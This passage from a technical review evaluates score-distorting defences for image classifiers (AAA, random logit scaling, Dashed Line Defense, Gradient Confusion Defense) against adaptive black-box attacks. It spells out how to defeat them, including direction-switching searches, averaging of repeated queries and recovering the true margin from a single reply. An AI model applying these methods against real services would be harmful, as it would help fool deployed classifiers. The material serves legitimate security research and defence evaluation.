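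They also doubted that real attackers would get this far. In their view, attacker and defender are in a "double-blind relationship", since the attacker doesn't know which defence the service uses. Finding out would take extra queries, and designing an attack against it considerable human effort. The opposite attack's result on the undefended network supports part of this argument. Accuracy stayed at 94.78%, so an attacker who mistakenly reversed direction fooled the model on no additional images.

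### Switching whenever the search stalls

Fu and colleagues found an attack that removes most of the guesswork. It begins as an ordinary Square Attack. After 23 consecutive candidates fail to lower the reported margin, it starts keeping candidates that raise the margin instead. After another 23 consecutive failures, it switches back, and it continues alternating until the label changes or the queries run out.

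They tested the attack with ε = 0.05 and 2,500 queries on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that each network classified correctly, so accuracy starts at 100%.

| Network | Attack | No defence | AAA, linear | AAA, sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | Ordinary | 1.6% | 73.4% | 52.4% |
| WideResNet-50 | Switching | 5.9% | 22.2% | 36.8% |
| RegNet-Y | Ordinary | 3.1% | 79.9% | 61.7% |
| RegNet-Y | Switching | 6.9% | 17.5% | 41.5% |
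| MaxViT-T | Ordinary | 15.1% | 91.9% | 70.5% |
| MaxViT-T | Switching | 39.1% | 40.6% | 56.3% |

On RegNet-Y, the switching attack reduced accuracy from 79.9% to 17.5% with the linear version and from 61.7% to 41.5% with the sine version. On MaxViT-T, the linear version added only 1.5 points of protection against this attack.

Switching also solves the problem the bands cause for the opposite attack. When the attacker stalls at a true margin of 6.1 and starts minimising again, they accept the drop from 11.9 to 0.1 and enter the lowest band. They soon stall there and go back to maximising, which can now take them to the boundary. The search can also slip back into the higher band, which wastes some queries.

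The sine curve fails for a similar reason. Fu and colleagues point out that each stretch of the curve can mislead an attacker who minimises or one who maximises, but never both. An image with a true margin of 5 could reach the boundary in three stages:

| Stage | True margin | Reported margin | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 to 4.3 | Falls from 1.4 to 0.2 | Minimises, then stalls |
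| 2 | 4.3 to 1.7 | Rises from 0.2 to 5.8 | Maximises, then stalls |
| 3 | 1.7 to 0 | Falls from 5.8 to 0 | Minimises until the label changes |

The sine version withstood Chen and colleagues' adaptive attacks because neither minimising nor maximising works throughout. An attacker who only minimised would stop after the first stage, and one who only maximised would start by moving away from the boundary. However, an attacker can use both directions.

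The sine version still kept 41.5% accuracy on RegNet-Y, compared with 6.9% for an undefended network. The shape of the curve suggests why. At a true margin of 4.3, the reported margin is at its lowest point, and small steps in either direction raise it. An attacker who starts maximising the reported margin there may move the true margin the right way, towards 1.7, or the wrong way, towards the next peak at about 7.7. They face the same uncertainty at every peak and trough. With the linear version, the reported margin slopes the same way throughout each band, and only the edges cause trouble.

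The smooth sine curve also made the defence weaker against attackers who don't adapt. Under the ordinary attack, accuracy on these three networks was 18 to 21 points lower with the sine version than with the linear version. A defender who chose the sine version would lose some protection against these attackers but gain some against those who adapt.

Less specialised tactics did little damage. Fu and colleagues tried simulated annealing, which sometimes keeps a worse candidate at random to avoid getting stuck. It lowered RegNet-Y's accuracy from 79.9% to 68.5% with the linear version and barely changed it with the sine version. The switching attack works better because it exploits a weakness that both versions share.

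Fu and colleagues ran each test once, and they chose the threshold of 23 failures because it helped the attacker most. A real attacker would have to find a good threshold by trial and error. They also had a reason to look for weaknesses in AAA, since the same paper introduces Dashed Line Defense, which breaks up the smooth stretches of the curve. But the results were consistent across three networks and held when they limited the Euclidean length of the change instead.

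### The Pendulum attack

Dashtbani and colleagues published the same idea, also in 2026, as the Pendulum attack, which reverses direction after k unsuccessful candidates in a row. They built it into Square Attack and tested it against the sine version on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with ε = 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries per image.

| Attack | Attack success rate | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|
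| Square Attack | 45.80% | 115 |
| Pendulum, k = 5 | 74.88% | 2,370 |
| Pendulum, k = 10 | 81.42% | 2,946 |

The ordinary attack already did better here than in Chen and colleagues' tests, probably in part because the larger ε allowed bigger steps. Dashtbani and colleagues also used bands of width 4, as in AAA's published code, instead of the 6 given in the AAA paper. Narrower bands are easier to jump out of, so their results may slightly understate how well AAA can work. Fu and colleagues found the same weakness with a width of 6, so band width cannot fully explain it.

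In another test of the sine version, allowing the ordinary attack 10,000 queries instead of 1,000 increased its success rate only from 44.0% to 46.21%. The Pendulum attack's advantage therefore comes from changing direction rather than from extra queries.

The attack is slow, though. Without a defence, Square Attack succeeded on every image in the main CIFAR-10 test and needed 115 queries on average. With the defence, the better Pendulum attack averaged 2,946 queries, not counting failed searches, which each used all 10,000. Including those, the attacker needs about 5,200 queries per success, 45 times as many as without the defence. At Clarifai's 2018 price of $2.40 per thousand queries, each success would cost about $12.50 instead of about 28 cents.

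That may deter someone who wants to fool the model on thousands of images, but not someone who needs a single adversarial example. It would also give the service more time to notice a long series of nearly identical images. Chen and colleagues expected a label-only attack to need thousands of queries too, so an attacker may gain little by using AAA's scores.

Javeri and colleagues later reported a smaller effect on an ImageNet network. Against AAA, the Pendulum attack succeeded on 40.53% of images and the ordinary attack on 26.74%. They allowed only 1,000 queries, which leaves few for changing direction. Their paper shares an author with the Pendulum paper, so it isn't an independent check. Fu and colleagues, a separate team that designed essentially the same attack, provide better confirmation.

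### Can a service rely on secrecy?

The switching attack uses only the reported margins, so keeping the width of the bands, the value of α, or the shape of the curve (line or sine) secret does not stop it. The argument from secrecy depends on attackers having to identify the defence before they can adapt to it, and with this attack they largely don't have to.

An attacker could use switching against every service, whether or not it has a defence. Switching works less well on an undefended model, however, because the attacker sometimes starts maximising an undistorted margin and undoes their own progress. The difference was small on RegNet-Y, where the switching attack left 6.9% of images correctly classified and the ordinary attack left 3.1%. It was much larger on MaxViT-T, at 39.1% against 15.1%. Secrecy about the defence would therefore give a service running MaxViT-T some real protection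 against an attacker who can run only one search per image.

An attacker with more queries can run the ordinary attack first and switch only if it fails. At worst, this doubles the number of queries. The increase may be much smaller, because a search that stops making progress after the first hundred queries is already a hint that something is distorting the scores.

The attacker could also test for the defence directly. They could take one image that the service labels "cat" and another that it labels "fox", and blend them in different proportions. By repeatedly halving the gap between two blends with different labels, they could find two nearly identical ones in about a dozen queries. An undefended model would report a near tie between "cat" and "fox" for both. The linear version of AAA has a target margin close to 6, so the service would report a clear win for "cat" on one blend and for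 "fox" on the other. This test follows from the formula, but none of these papers includes it. It would miss the sine version, whose reported margin does fall to zero at the boundary. But further from the boundary, that margin would swing between nearly 0 and nearly 6 while the label stayed the same.

The attacker could run either test on their own pictures and would need to do so only once per service, as with the tests that identify a preprocessor.

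The attack takes less human effort than it did in 2022, when someone still had to think of switching direction. Both groups have now published the method, and it takes only a few extra lines of code. A defender could invent a new curve and keep it secret, but if that curve also has long smooth stretches, the same attack should work on it unchanged. Secrecy is most useful against people who run standard attack software and give up when it fails.

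## Does randomising the scores work better than distorting them by a fixed rule?

AAA returns the same false margin every time it receives the same image, so an attacker can trace how that margin rises and falls as the image changes. Randomising the scores afresh for every query removes this fixed pattern, but the random errors tend to cancel when an attacker repeats a query and averages the results.

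### Noise on uncertain answers

Aithal and Li (2022), in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, add noise only when the model is unsure. If F(x) is the list of class scores, the service returns

F(x) if max F(x) > θ, and F(x) + V otherwise,

where V contains a separate Gaussian draw for each class, with standard deviation σ. Aithal and Li call these scores logits, but they are the probabilities after softmax, and the defence clips the noisy values to between 0 and 1. The threshold θ limits the harm to honest users, whose images usually get confident answers. An attacker who pushes an image towards the decision boundary has to pass through less confident ones.

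This defence can change the label, because each class gets its own noise. Suppose θ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, and the model gives an image 45% cat, 42% fox and 13% dog. The noise puts fox above cat on about 42% of queries. The effect is much stronger with 1,000 classes, since the largest noise value among the other 999 classes is usually around 0.32. An ImageNet photograph with a top confidence of 20% would therefore usually get an almost random label.

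Such photographs are rare enough that the defence reduces accuracy only modestly. With σ = 0.1 and θ = 0.3, ImageNet models lost between 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points of accuracy, but with θ above 0.6 they lost nearly 5. The defence also hinders label-only attackers. HopSkipJump's success rate in targeted attacks on ImageNet fell from 100% to 34% with θ = 0.1, and to zero with θ = 0.3.

The threshold also leaves a gap at the decision boundary, where the top two classes tie and so neither can have more than 50%. With θ = 0.3, an attacker can cross from cat to fox at a point where each has 45% and see exact scores throughout. This may be why untargeted attacks did better than targeted ones. On 100 ImageNet images with θ = 0.3, Square Attack still succeeded on 38% and SimBA on 96%. Raising θ to 0.4 reduced these figures to 30% and 0%.

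As with diffusion purifiers, an attacker facing random labels can resubmit the same image until the answer is wrong. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the "Nag Factor" in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. If a service adds noise with σ = 1 to every logit of the cat image (4.0, 2.5 and 1.0), fox beats cat on about 14% of queries. An attacker who submits the unaltered photograph 15 times then has a 90% chance of seeing "fox" at least once.

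### One random factor for all the logits

Dashtbani and colleagues avoid label changes by multiplying every logit by the same random number. Their Random Logit Scaling returns

z′ = m · z, with m drawn uniformly between a and b for each query.

Both a and b are positive, so the defence preserves the order of the classes and therefore the predicted label. A factor above 1 overstates the model's confidence, and a factor below 1 understates it. Of the two main settings, one draws m from the range 0.5 to 10 and the other from 0.5 to 1,000.

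Suppose an attacker using random search first queries the cat image, which has a true logit margin of 1.5, and m happens to be 0.6. The attacker records a margin of 0.9. Candidate A from the first section, with a true margin of 1.2, is a real improvement, but its reported margin falls below 0.9 only if m is less than 0.75. With m between 0.5 and 10, this happens on about one query in 38, so the attacker will almost certainly discard candidate A.

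A large first draw has the opposite effect. If m = 8, the attacker records a margin of 12 and would accept candidate B about 61% of the time, even though its true margin has risen to 1.9. But the search always keeps the lowest margin it has seen, so it eventually records a margin from an unusually small draw and then stalls. This fits the levelling-off of success rates in Dashtbani and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10. Allowing Square Attack 10,000 queries instead of 1,000 raised its success rate only from 51.30% to 56.41% with the narrow range, and from 44.5% to 46.17% with the wide one.

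### Tests with ordinary attacks

Javeri and colleagues compared both kinds of randomness with the sine version of AAA on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They used 1,000 images and allowed 1,000 queries per image. The table gives attack success rates. BruSLe changes only a few pixels, while the other attacks can change every value by up to ε = 0.05.

| Attack | No defence | Noise on logits | Random scaling (0.5 to 10) | AAA, sine |
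|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 99.38% | 64.09% | 47.31% | 43.41% |
| SignHunter | 98.97% | 38.83% | 21.06% | 32.09% |
| Bandits | 98.03% | 47.70% | 25.11% | 38.08% |
| BruSLe | 79.78% | 68.6% | 51.77% | 66.78% |

Random scaling defended better than logit noise against every attack, and better than AAA against every attack except Square Attack. Random scaling did not reduce accuracy, whereas logit noise reduced it by 0.6 percentage points.

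Javeri and colleagues describe their version of Aithal and Li's defence as noise with σ = 1 on the logits and mention no threshold, so the noise column does not directly test the original defence. The column's attack success rates may also include chance misclassifications, since Square Attack stops at the first wrong label even if the same image would be classified correctly on the next query.

The scaling paper's own figures come from the same kind of network with 10,000 queries per image. Square Attack succeeded on 66.19% of images with logit noise, 59.85% with scaling from 0.5 to 10, 43.05% with scaling from 0.5 to 1,000, and 45.80% with AAA's sine version. On an ImageNet network, it succeeded on 59.55% with the narrow scaling range, 48.52% with the wide range, and 57.20% with AAA. Scaling therefore beat AAA against Square Attack only when the range was very wide. The wide range beat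 AAA by larger margins against SignHunter, which succeeded on 17.85% of images versus 32.61% on CIFAR-10, and 21.41% versus 41.00% on ImageNet.

These figures are less precise than they look. When Dashtbani and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test on all 10,000 test images, Square Attack succeeded on 69.3% with the narrow range and 53.0% with the wide one, about ten points more than on the sample of 1,000. Sampling error would explain only two or three points of that difference. The two papers also share an author.

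Random scaling also protects much less when the attacker may make larger changes. With ε = 0.1, Square Attack succeeded on 93.78% of CIFAR-10 images with the narrow range and 85.48% with the wide one. At that size, many random squares change the label without guidance from the scores.

### What averaging recovers

Suppose the service returns the true margin M plus a random error with mean zero and variance s². The sum of k independent errors has variance k·s². Dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k², so the attacker's average over k queries has variance

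k·s² / k² = s²/k.

The true margin is the same in every answer, so averaging the answers leaves it unchanged. Noise makes the attacker send more queries but does not remove the information they are looking for.

If the noise on each logit has σ = 1, the error in a margin, which is the difference between two logits, has variance 2. The difference between the average margins of two images then has variance 4/k, or a standard deviation of 2/√k. The step from the original cat image to candidate A lowers the margin by 0.3, far less than the noise. If fox remains the second-highest class, the chance of deciding wrongly is Φ(−0.3√k/2), where Φ is the Gaussian probability used earlier for randomised smoothing.

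| Queries per image | Chance of a wrong decision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 44% |
| 10 | 32% |
| 100 | 6.7% |
| 400 | 0.1% |

With one query, the attacker's decision is little better than chance. Being right 95% of the time takes about 120 queries per image, and detecting an improvement half as large would take four times as many. In Javeri and colleagues' test, Square Attack averaged 112 queries per success against an undefended model. Making each query 120 times would bring that to about 13,500 and, at Clarifai's 2018 price, raise the cost from 27 cents to about $32. This probably overstates the cost, because a search can succeed despite many wrong decisions. But an attacker limited to 1,000 queries could test only eight candidates this carefully.

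An attacker who receives probabilities computed from noisy logits should take logarithms before averaging, because differences between log-probabilities equal differences between logits. Aithal and Li's clipping shifts the averages slightly, but a class with a higher true score still has a higher average. In their tests, larger query limits and different step sizes didn't help the attacks much, but neither change is a substitute for averaging repeated answers.

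Averaging also works against random scaling. With m between 0.5 and 10, the average factor is 5.25, so the average reported logit margin approaches 5.25·M, which is too large but keeps the margins in the right order. The random error grows with the margin, which makes confidently classified images much harder to attack. By the same calculation as before, detecting a drop in the margin from 1.5 to 1.2 takes about 30 queries per image, while detecting an equal drop from 14.4 to 14.1 takes about 3,300. Dashtbani and colleagues accept that enough repeated queries could eliminate the randomness, but argue that they would make the attack expensive and easier to detect.

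### Fixing the noise for each image

A defender can give the same image the same answer every time, so that an attacker can't average out the noise by repeating a query. The service could do this by generating the random numbers from a secret key combined with the image.

The attacker can respond by changing one pixel by 1/255, which barely changes the true margin but makes the key produce new noise. The attacker can then average over many nearly identical images instead of many copies of one.

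The defender could give similar images the same noise. But if the attacker's current image and the next candidate both receive the error n, then

(M₂ + n) − (M₁ + n) = M₂ − M₁,

and the comparison is exact. A shared scaling factor doesn't help either, because m·M₂ is smaller than m·M₁ whenever M₂ is smaller than M₁. Noise that varies quickly from image to image can therefore be averaged away, while noise that varies slowly cancels when the attacker compares neighbouring images.

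Fixed noise stops an attacker from changing the label by resubmitting the same image. Lucas and colleagues compared randomised smoothing with a version that used the same random numbers for every prediction, and the fixed version was more robust against repeated attempts. With noise on the logits, however, fixing it also makes some mistakes permanent. If the noise changes the label on an honest user's photograph from "cat" to "fox", the user will get "fox" every time they submit it.

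A fixed pattern can also be an easier target for an attacker who has the model. When Lucas and colleagues attacked the purifier DiffPure with a version of PGD, DiffPure kept 88% accuracy with new noise for each query, 83% when it alternated between two noise patterns, and 67% with a single pattern. They concluded that most of the protection came from the purification itself, but the randomness added some in this case.

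### Making the scaling factor cancel

Random scaling multiplies every logit in an answer by the same factor, which creates a weakness that logit noise does not have. The attack below follows from the formula and is not a published result. Dashtbani and colleagues tested their defence against averaging, but not against this attack.

They show that scaling raises the ratio of any two probabilities to the power m:

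p′_i / p′_j = (p_i / p_j)^m.

Taking logarithms gives

ln p′_i − ln p′_j = m (z_i − z_j).

The attacker can divide one such difference by another. With cat as class 1, fox as class 2 and dog as class 3,

r = (ln p′₁ − ln p′₂) / (ln p′₁ − ln p′₃) = m(z₁ − z₂) / m(z₁ − z₃) = (z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃).

The factor m has gone, and the attacker needed only one query. For the cat image the answer is always 1.5/3.0 = 0.5:

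| m | Cat | Fox | Dog | ln(cat/fox) | ln(cat/dog) | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.0% | 27.9% | 13.2% | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 78.6% | 17.5% | 3.9% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 95.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% | 3.0 | 6.0 | 0.5 |

If the dog logit stays at 1.0, r is 0.43 for candidate A and 0.61 for candidate B. An attacker who tries to lower r keeps A and discards B, whatever factors the service draws. At the boundary between cat and fox, r is zero. While cat ranks first, r is the DLR loss from AutoAttack with its sign changed, and the random factor doesn't affect it for the same reason that the scale of the logits doesn't.

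The ratio isn't a perfect guide, because it also falls when dog becomes less likely and the margin over fox stays the same. With more classes, the attacker can divide the margin by the standard deviation of all the log-probabilities, which also grows in proportion to m and depends less on any one class. With only two classes, the attacker has a single difference and nothing to divide it by, and so has to go back to averaging.

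The calculation needs precise scores for at least three classes. If the service rounds probabilities to two decimals, m = 0.5 gives 0.59, 0.28 and 0.13, and the calculated r is 0.49, which is close enough. But with m = 2, the probability of dog rounds to zero, so its logarithm is undefined. On this image, with m between 0.5 and 10, only about 13% of answers would give dog a rounded probability above zero.

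Very large factors can have the same effect without deliberate rounding. In *ADS-C*, a study of model stealing, Ullah and Khojasteh (2026) found a median margin of 14.4 on a CIFAR-10 network. At that margin, any factor above about 7.2 makes even the second-ranked class's probability too small to store in single precision, so the service returns 1 for the top class and 0 for the others. This would happen on about 29% of queries with the narrow range and 99% with the wide one. Javeri and colleagues also suspect that random scaling produces such answers.

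The wide range therefore seems to work mainly by hiding the scores. An attacker who receives 1 for cat and 0 for everything else learns only the label, just as they would from a service that returned no scores. Square Attack's successful runs on the ImageNet network with the wide range took an average of 14 queries, which suggests that most succeeded through the attack's first large changes, before the scores could help much. The other attacks averaged between 21 and about 2,650 queries, so this explanation may not hold for all of them.

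This protection disappears if the service returns logits, because a logit of several thousand is easy to store. In Dashtbani and colleagues' stated threat model, the service returns the scaled logits, so the attacker can skip the logarithms and compute r directly. Widening the range also barely affects averaging. Detecting the step from 1.5 to 1.2 would take about 37 queries per image instead of 30, because the factor's spread relative to its average hardly changes.

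## Do the newest fixed-rule defences survive attackers who adapt?

A fixed rule adds no random errors for an attacker to average out. But AAA's reported margin has long smooth stretches, and an attacker who switches direction can use them to find the decision boundary. Two designs from 2026 keep the fixed rule and try to remove that weakness. Dashed Line Defense breaks the stretches into pieces too short to follow. Gradient Confusion Defense uses the network's own gradients to steer the attacker in a less useful direction.

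Dashed Line Defense and Gradient Confusion Defense both beat AAA in their inventors' tests against adaptive attackers. But anyone who knows Dashed Line Defense's two settings can work out the true margin from a single reply, an attack its inventors did not try. The adaptive attacks on Gradient Confusion Defense were less effective than an ordinary attack on the same network.

### Two branches

Dashed Line Defense, by Fu and colleagues, divides the possible margins into bands of width τ, as AAA does. Let m be the true margin and b = ⌊m/τ⌋ · τ the bottom of its band. The defence reports one of two values:

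high = b + hτ + (1 − h)(m − b),
low = b + hτ − h(m − b).

The reported margin rises with the true margin on the high branch and falls as the true margin rises on the low branch. The setting h, between 0 and 1, determines where the branches meet. Fu and colleagues use τ = 6 and h = 0.3, so the branches in the lowest band are 1.8 + 0.7m and 1.8 − 0.3m.

The true margin's position within its band determines which branch applies. In the main tests, each band has 50 alternating high and low slices, each 0.12 wide. A graph of the reported margin therefore looks like two dashed lines.

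| True margin | High branch | Low branch | Branch in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | 5.37 | 0.27 | High |
| 5.0 | 5.30 | 0.30 | Low |
| 4.0 | 4.60 | 0.60 | Low |
| 3.9 | 4.53 | 0.63 | High |
| 1.0 | 2.50 | 1.50 | High |

The defence produces the reported margin by changing only the top class's score. That class always keeps the highest score, so the predicted label never changes.

Suppose an attacker starts at a true margin of 5.1, reported as 5.37, and finds a candidate at 4.0, reported as 0.60. The attacker accepts it, which lowers the true margin, but the search is now trapped. Every smaller true margin in the band has a reported margin above 0.60, so the attacker rejects candidates at 3.9 and even at 1.0, but would accept one at 5.0, which is reported as 0.30. The search tends to drift back towards 6, where the low branch approaches zero, and only a step large enough to change the label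 would get it out.

Switching direction doesn't reliably help. An attacker who starts at a true margin of 4.0 and maximises the reported margin would accept a useful candidate at 3.8, which is reported as 0.66. But once they accept a candidate on the high branch, maximising favours larger true margins and moves the search away from the boundary. Each direction works on only one branch, and the branches alternate every 0.12.

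### Tests with four tactics

Fu and colleagues tested four versions of Square Attack with ε = 0.05 and 2,500 queries per image. Two were the ordinary and switching versions. The third, "exploring", accepts a worse candidate half the time. The fourth uses simulated annealing, which accepts worse candidates often at first and more rarely later. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that WideResNet-50 classified correctly without a defence.

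| Tactic | No defence | Input noise (0.02) | AAA, sine | AAA, linear | Dashed Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.6% | 53.3% | 52.4% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| Switching | 5.9% | 55.7% | 36.8% | 22.2% | 71.9% |
| Exploring | 36.4% | 53.1% | 55.8% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 61.9% | 60.9% |
| Lowest of the four | 1.6% | 53.1% | 36.8% | 22.2% | 60.9% |

The switching attack cut accuracy to 22.2% with the linear version of AAA, but with Dashed Line Defense accuracy was less than half a percentage point lower than under the ordinary attack. Dashed Line Defense also had the highest worst-case accuracy on the other two networks, with 66.3% on RegNet-Y and 81.4% on MaxViT-T, compared with 41.5% and 56.3% for the sine version of AAA.

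The exact pattern of slices seems to matter little. In tests with a larger limit, ε = 0.07, the defence weakened noticeably only when more than 90% of each band used the high branch. The switching attack became effective when less than 1.5% of each band used it, because the low branch then forms an almost unbroken line like AAA's. Very wide slices had the same weakness. Narrower bands distort the scores less but also protect less, especially against attackers allowed larger changes.

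### What the theorems promise

Fu and colleagues also prove a limit on how often the ordinary attack can succeed. The proof covers a randomised variant, which picks the high branch with probability p for each query. If one step of the search can change the margin by at most Δ, an attacker with unlimited queries succeeds with probability no greater than

p^⌊(τ − Δ)/Δ⌋.

The exponent counts the steps needed to cross the lowest band. The attacker has to land on the high branch every time, because one accepted candidate on the low branch traps the search. With p = 0.5 and τ = 6, the limit depends heavily on the size of the steps:

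| Largest change in margin per step | Highest possible success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05% |
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 50% |

According to the theorem, the ordinary attack should almost never succeed when its steps are small. In the experiment on WideResNet-50, it succeeded on 29.8% of images with the randomised variant and 27.7% with the fixed rule.

The theorem's conditions probably fail for many images, though the theorem itself is correct. One condition is that the image starts with a true margin of at least 6, and a photograph that is hard for the network to classify may start much closer to the boundary. Another condition limits how far each candidate can be from the current image. Square Attack's opening stripes change every colour value by the full ε, and its early squares are large, so a step may change the margin by several logits. Fu and colleagues report neither the starting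 margins nor the size of the steps, so readers cannot tell which condition fails more often.

Their theorem about the switching attack promises less. It says that the attacker must expect to change direction at least

2 ⌊(τ − 2Δ)/Δ⌋ · p(1 − p)

times. With Δ = 1 this comes to 2 changes, and with Δ = 0.1 to 29. Each change costs the attacker 23 failed candidates, so even 29 changes would take only 667 queries out of 2,500. The evidence that switching fails therefore comes from the experiments.

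### A weak worst case

Simulated annealing was the most effective attack against Dashed Line Defense, but it is weak even against undefended models. An undefended WideResNet-50 still classified 58.1% of images correctly under simulated annealing, compared with 1.6% under ordinary Square Attack. The defence raised accuracy under simulated annealing by only 2.8 percentage points. When Fu and colleagues instead limited the Euclidean length of the change to each image, accuracy under simulated annealing was 81.6% on the undefended MaxViT-T and 81.5% on the defended one.

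The settings may explain why the attack is so weak. It accepts a worse candidate with probability

exp(−(increase in reported margin)/temperature).

The temperature starts at 25 and falls by 0.3% per step. The attack initially accepts a candidate whose reported margin is 5 higher 82% of the time, and after 500 steps it still does so 41% of the time. The search is therefore almost random for much of its budget. Fu and colleagues say they chose these settings to favour the attacker, and the settings may be the best available for this tactic. Even so, 60.9% is only the lowest figure among four attacks, and a better attack could reduce it much further.

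In Fu and colleagues' table, Dashed Line Defense has the best worst-case result among the defences and tactics they tried. They describe their result as a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither attacker nor defender could do better by changing strategy alone. The table doesn't support that, because a defender facing simulated annealing on WideResNet-50 would do slightly better with the linear version of AAA, at 61.9%.

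The randomised variant is a useful check on the four tactics because its inventors know how to break it. An attacker can submit the same image until two different margins come back. The larger must come from the high branch, which rises and falls with the true margin, so the attacker can minimise it and ignore the smaller one. Fu and colleagues estimate that this takes 5 queries per image on average when p = 0.5. The correct figure is 3, since each query after the first has an even chance of showing the other branch. They recommend the fixed rule because of this attack.

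Yet the randomised variant did just as well in their tests. Its lowest accuracy on WideResNet-50 was 61.3%, compared with 60.9% for the fixed rule. The four tactics therefore failed to expose a weakness in the randomised variant that the inventors describe, and they could have missed one in the fixed rule too.

### Reading the true margin from one reply

The fixed rule does have such a weakness. According to Fu and colleagues, the attacker cannot tell which branch a reported margin comes from. But in the lowest band, the high branch never goes below 1.8 and the low branch never goes above it. An attacker who knows that τ = 6 and h = 0.3 can therefore identify the branch and solve for the true margin:

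m = (r − 1.8)/0.7 if the reported margin r is above 1.8,
m = (1.8 − r)/0.3 if it is below.

A reported margin of 2.5 means a true margin of 1, and a reported margin of 0.6 means a true margin of 4. The same method works in higher bands, because the reported margin is always in the same band as the true one. The attacker doesn't need to know which slices are high and which are low.

Once an attacker recovers the true margin from each reply, they can run ordinary Square Attack as if there were no defence, without extra queries. If the service returns probabilities, the attacker first takes the logarithm of the ratio between the top two. Ordinary Square Attack left 1.6% of images correctly classified on WideResNet-50. The margin-recovery attack follows from the formula and is not a published result.

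Keeping τ and h secret would not help for long. Fu and colleagues have published their code and default settings, and a service that chose its own values would reveal them near the decision boundary, because both branches approach hτ as the true margin approaches zero. An attacker who blends a picture of a cat with one of a fox until the label is about to change would see a margin of 1.8 where an undefended model would report a near tie. If the attacker then changes the blend slightly, the reported margin moves 0.7 times as fast as the true one in high slices and 0.3 times as fast, in the opposite direction, in low ones. The ratio of the two slopes gives h = 0.3, and 1.8/0.3 gives τ = 6.

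An attacker who doesn't know the settings could also adapt the attack on the randomised variant. Instead of repeating one image, they would submit several slightly different versions of it, whose true margins are close but fall in different slices. The highest reported margin probably comes from the high branch. If each version is equally likely to land on either branch, the chance that all five of five versions land on the low one is about 3%. This would take five times as many queries, but Square Attack needed an average of only 73 on an undefended ResNet-50, so the total should still be well within a budget of 2,500.

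Averaging the versions would be much less efficient. Over many slices, the average reported margin changes p − h times as fast as the true margin, where p is now the share of high slices. With the published settings this factor is 0.2, so the average moves in the same direction as the true margin. But around a true margin of 5, individual replies jump between about 5.3 and 0.3, so detecting an improvement of 0.3 in the true margin would take roughly 9,000 queries per candidate.

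An earlier defence called k-winners-take-all also makes the loss jump as the image changes, by keeping only the largest few outputs from units inside the network. SecML-Torch's *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial for a security-testing library, uses that defence as an exercise in averaging gradients. Against Dashed Line Defense, the attacker can do better than averaging, because they can tell from the gap between the branches which one is in use.

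A defender could make the branches overlap, so that the same reported margin could come from two different original margins, as with the reverse sigmoid. This would make the defence harder to invert, but it would also make the trap easier to escape. A candidate on the low branch attracts the search because its reported margin is lower than any on the high branch in the same band, and overlap would remove that gap.

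### Bending the gradient

AAA and Dashed Line Defense change how large the margin appears. Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD), by Javeri and colleagues, tries to change which pixels seem to matter. Let f be the true margin between the two highest probabilities and f̃ the margin the attacker sees. For each image, the defence looks for probabilities ỹ that minimise

⟨∇_x f(x), ∇_x f̃(x)⟩, subject to ‖ỹ − y‖₁ ≤ ξ.

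The brackets denote the inner product of the two gradients. It is positive when they point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. The distortion budget ξ, which Javeri and colleagues set to 0.5, limits the sum of the changes to all the probabilities.

The returned probabilities affect the direction because softmax ties the classes together. Let i be the top class and j the runner-up in the undefended scores, and let k be any other class. GCD treats the gradient of the reported margin as a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits, with weights

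w_i = ỹ_i (1 − ỹ_i + ỹ_j),
w_j = −ỹ_j (1 + ỹ_i − ỹ_j),
w_k = −ỹ_k (ỹ_i − ỹ_j).

For the cat image, moving some probability from cat to dog would have this effect:

| | Cat | Fox | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 78.6% | 17.5% | 3.9% |
| Weight | 0.306 | −0.282 | −0.024 |
| Returned probability | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Weight | 0.374 | −0.304 | −0.070 |

An attacker who follows the new weights puts about three times as much weight on making the image look like a dog, although fox is still the nearest competing class. The probabilities change by 0.47 in total, just within the budget.

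The best choice of ỹ depends on how the pixels affect each logit. This information is in the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every logit with respect to every pixel value. GCD uses it to compute target weights

w* = −G v, where G_kl = ⟨∇_x z_k, ∇_x z_l⟩

and v is the list of weights without the defence. Each entry of G measures how far two logits depend on the same pixels in the same way. A numerical solver then looks for probabilities whose weights match w* as closely as the distortion budget allows. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, which would make this slow, so there the solver adjusts only 20 probabilities.

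Finally, GCD rescales the results to sum to 1 and restores the original top label if it has changed. If cat was the top label but now has 40% to fox's 45%, the defence swaps the two values. Javeri and colleagues say that this rarely happens, and they measured no loss of accuracy on clean images. Neither the rescaling nor the swap enforces the distortion budget, and the average change on ImageNet was 0.58, above the limit of 0.5.

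Javeri and colleagues assume in their derivation that, because the altered logits have values similar to the true ones, they respond to the pixels in almost the same way. This is questionable, because functions with similar values can have very different slopes, and the whole defence depends on that fact. GCD also solves the problem again for every query, so when an attacker compares the outputs for two images, part of the difference comes from the solver selecting different probabilities. The weights above do not include that part.

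### Results against ordinary attacks

Javeri and colleagues allowed each attack 1,000 queries per image and used 1,000 images from each dataset. The table compares attack success rates for GCD and the sine version of AAA on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and on ViT-B/16, a transformer network for ImageNet. "Euclidean" marks attacks that limit the length of the whole change to an image.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, AAA | CIFAR-10, GCD | ViT-B/16, AAA | ViT-B/16, GCD |
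|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 43.41% | 30.71% | 26.74% | 33.83% |
| Square Attack, Euclidean | 9.77% | 4.15% | 10.9% | 12.38% |
| SignHunter | 32.09% | 14.53% | 15.1% | 21.44% |
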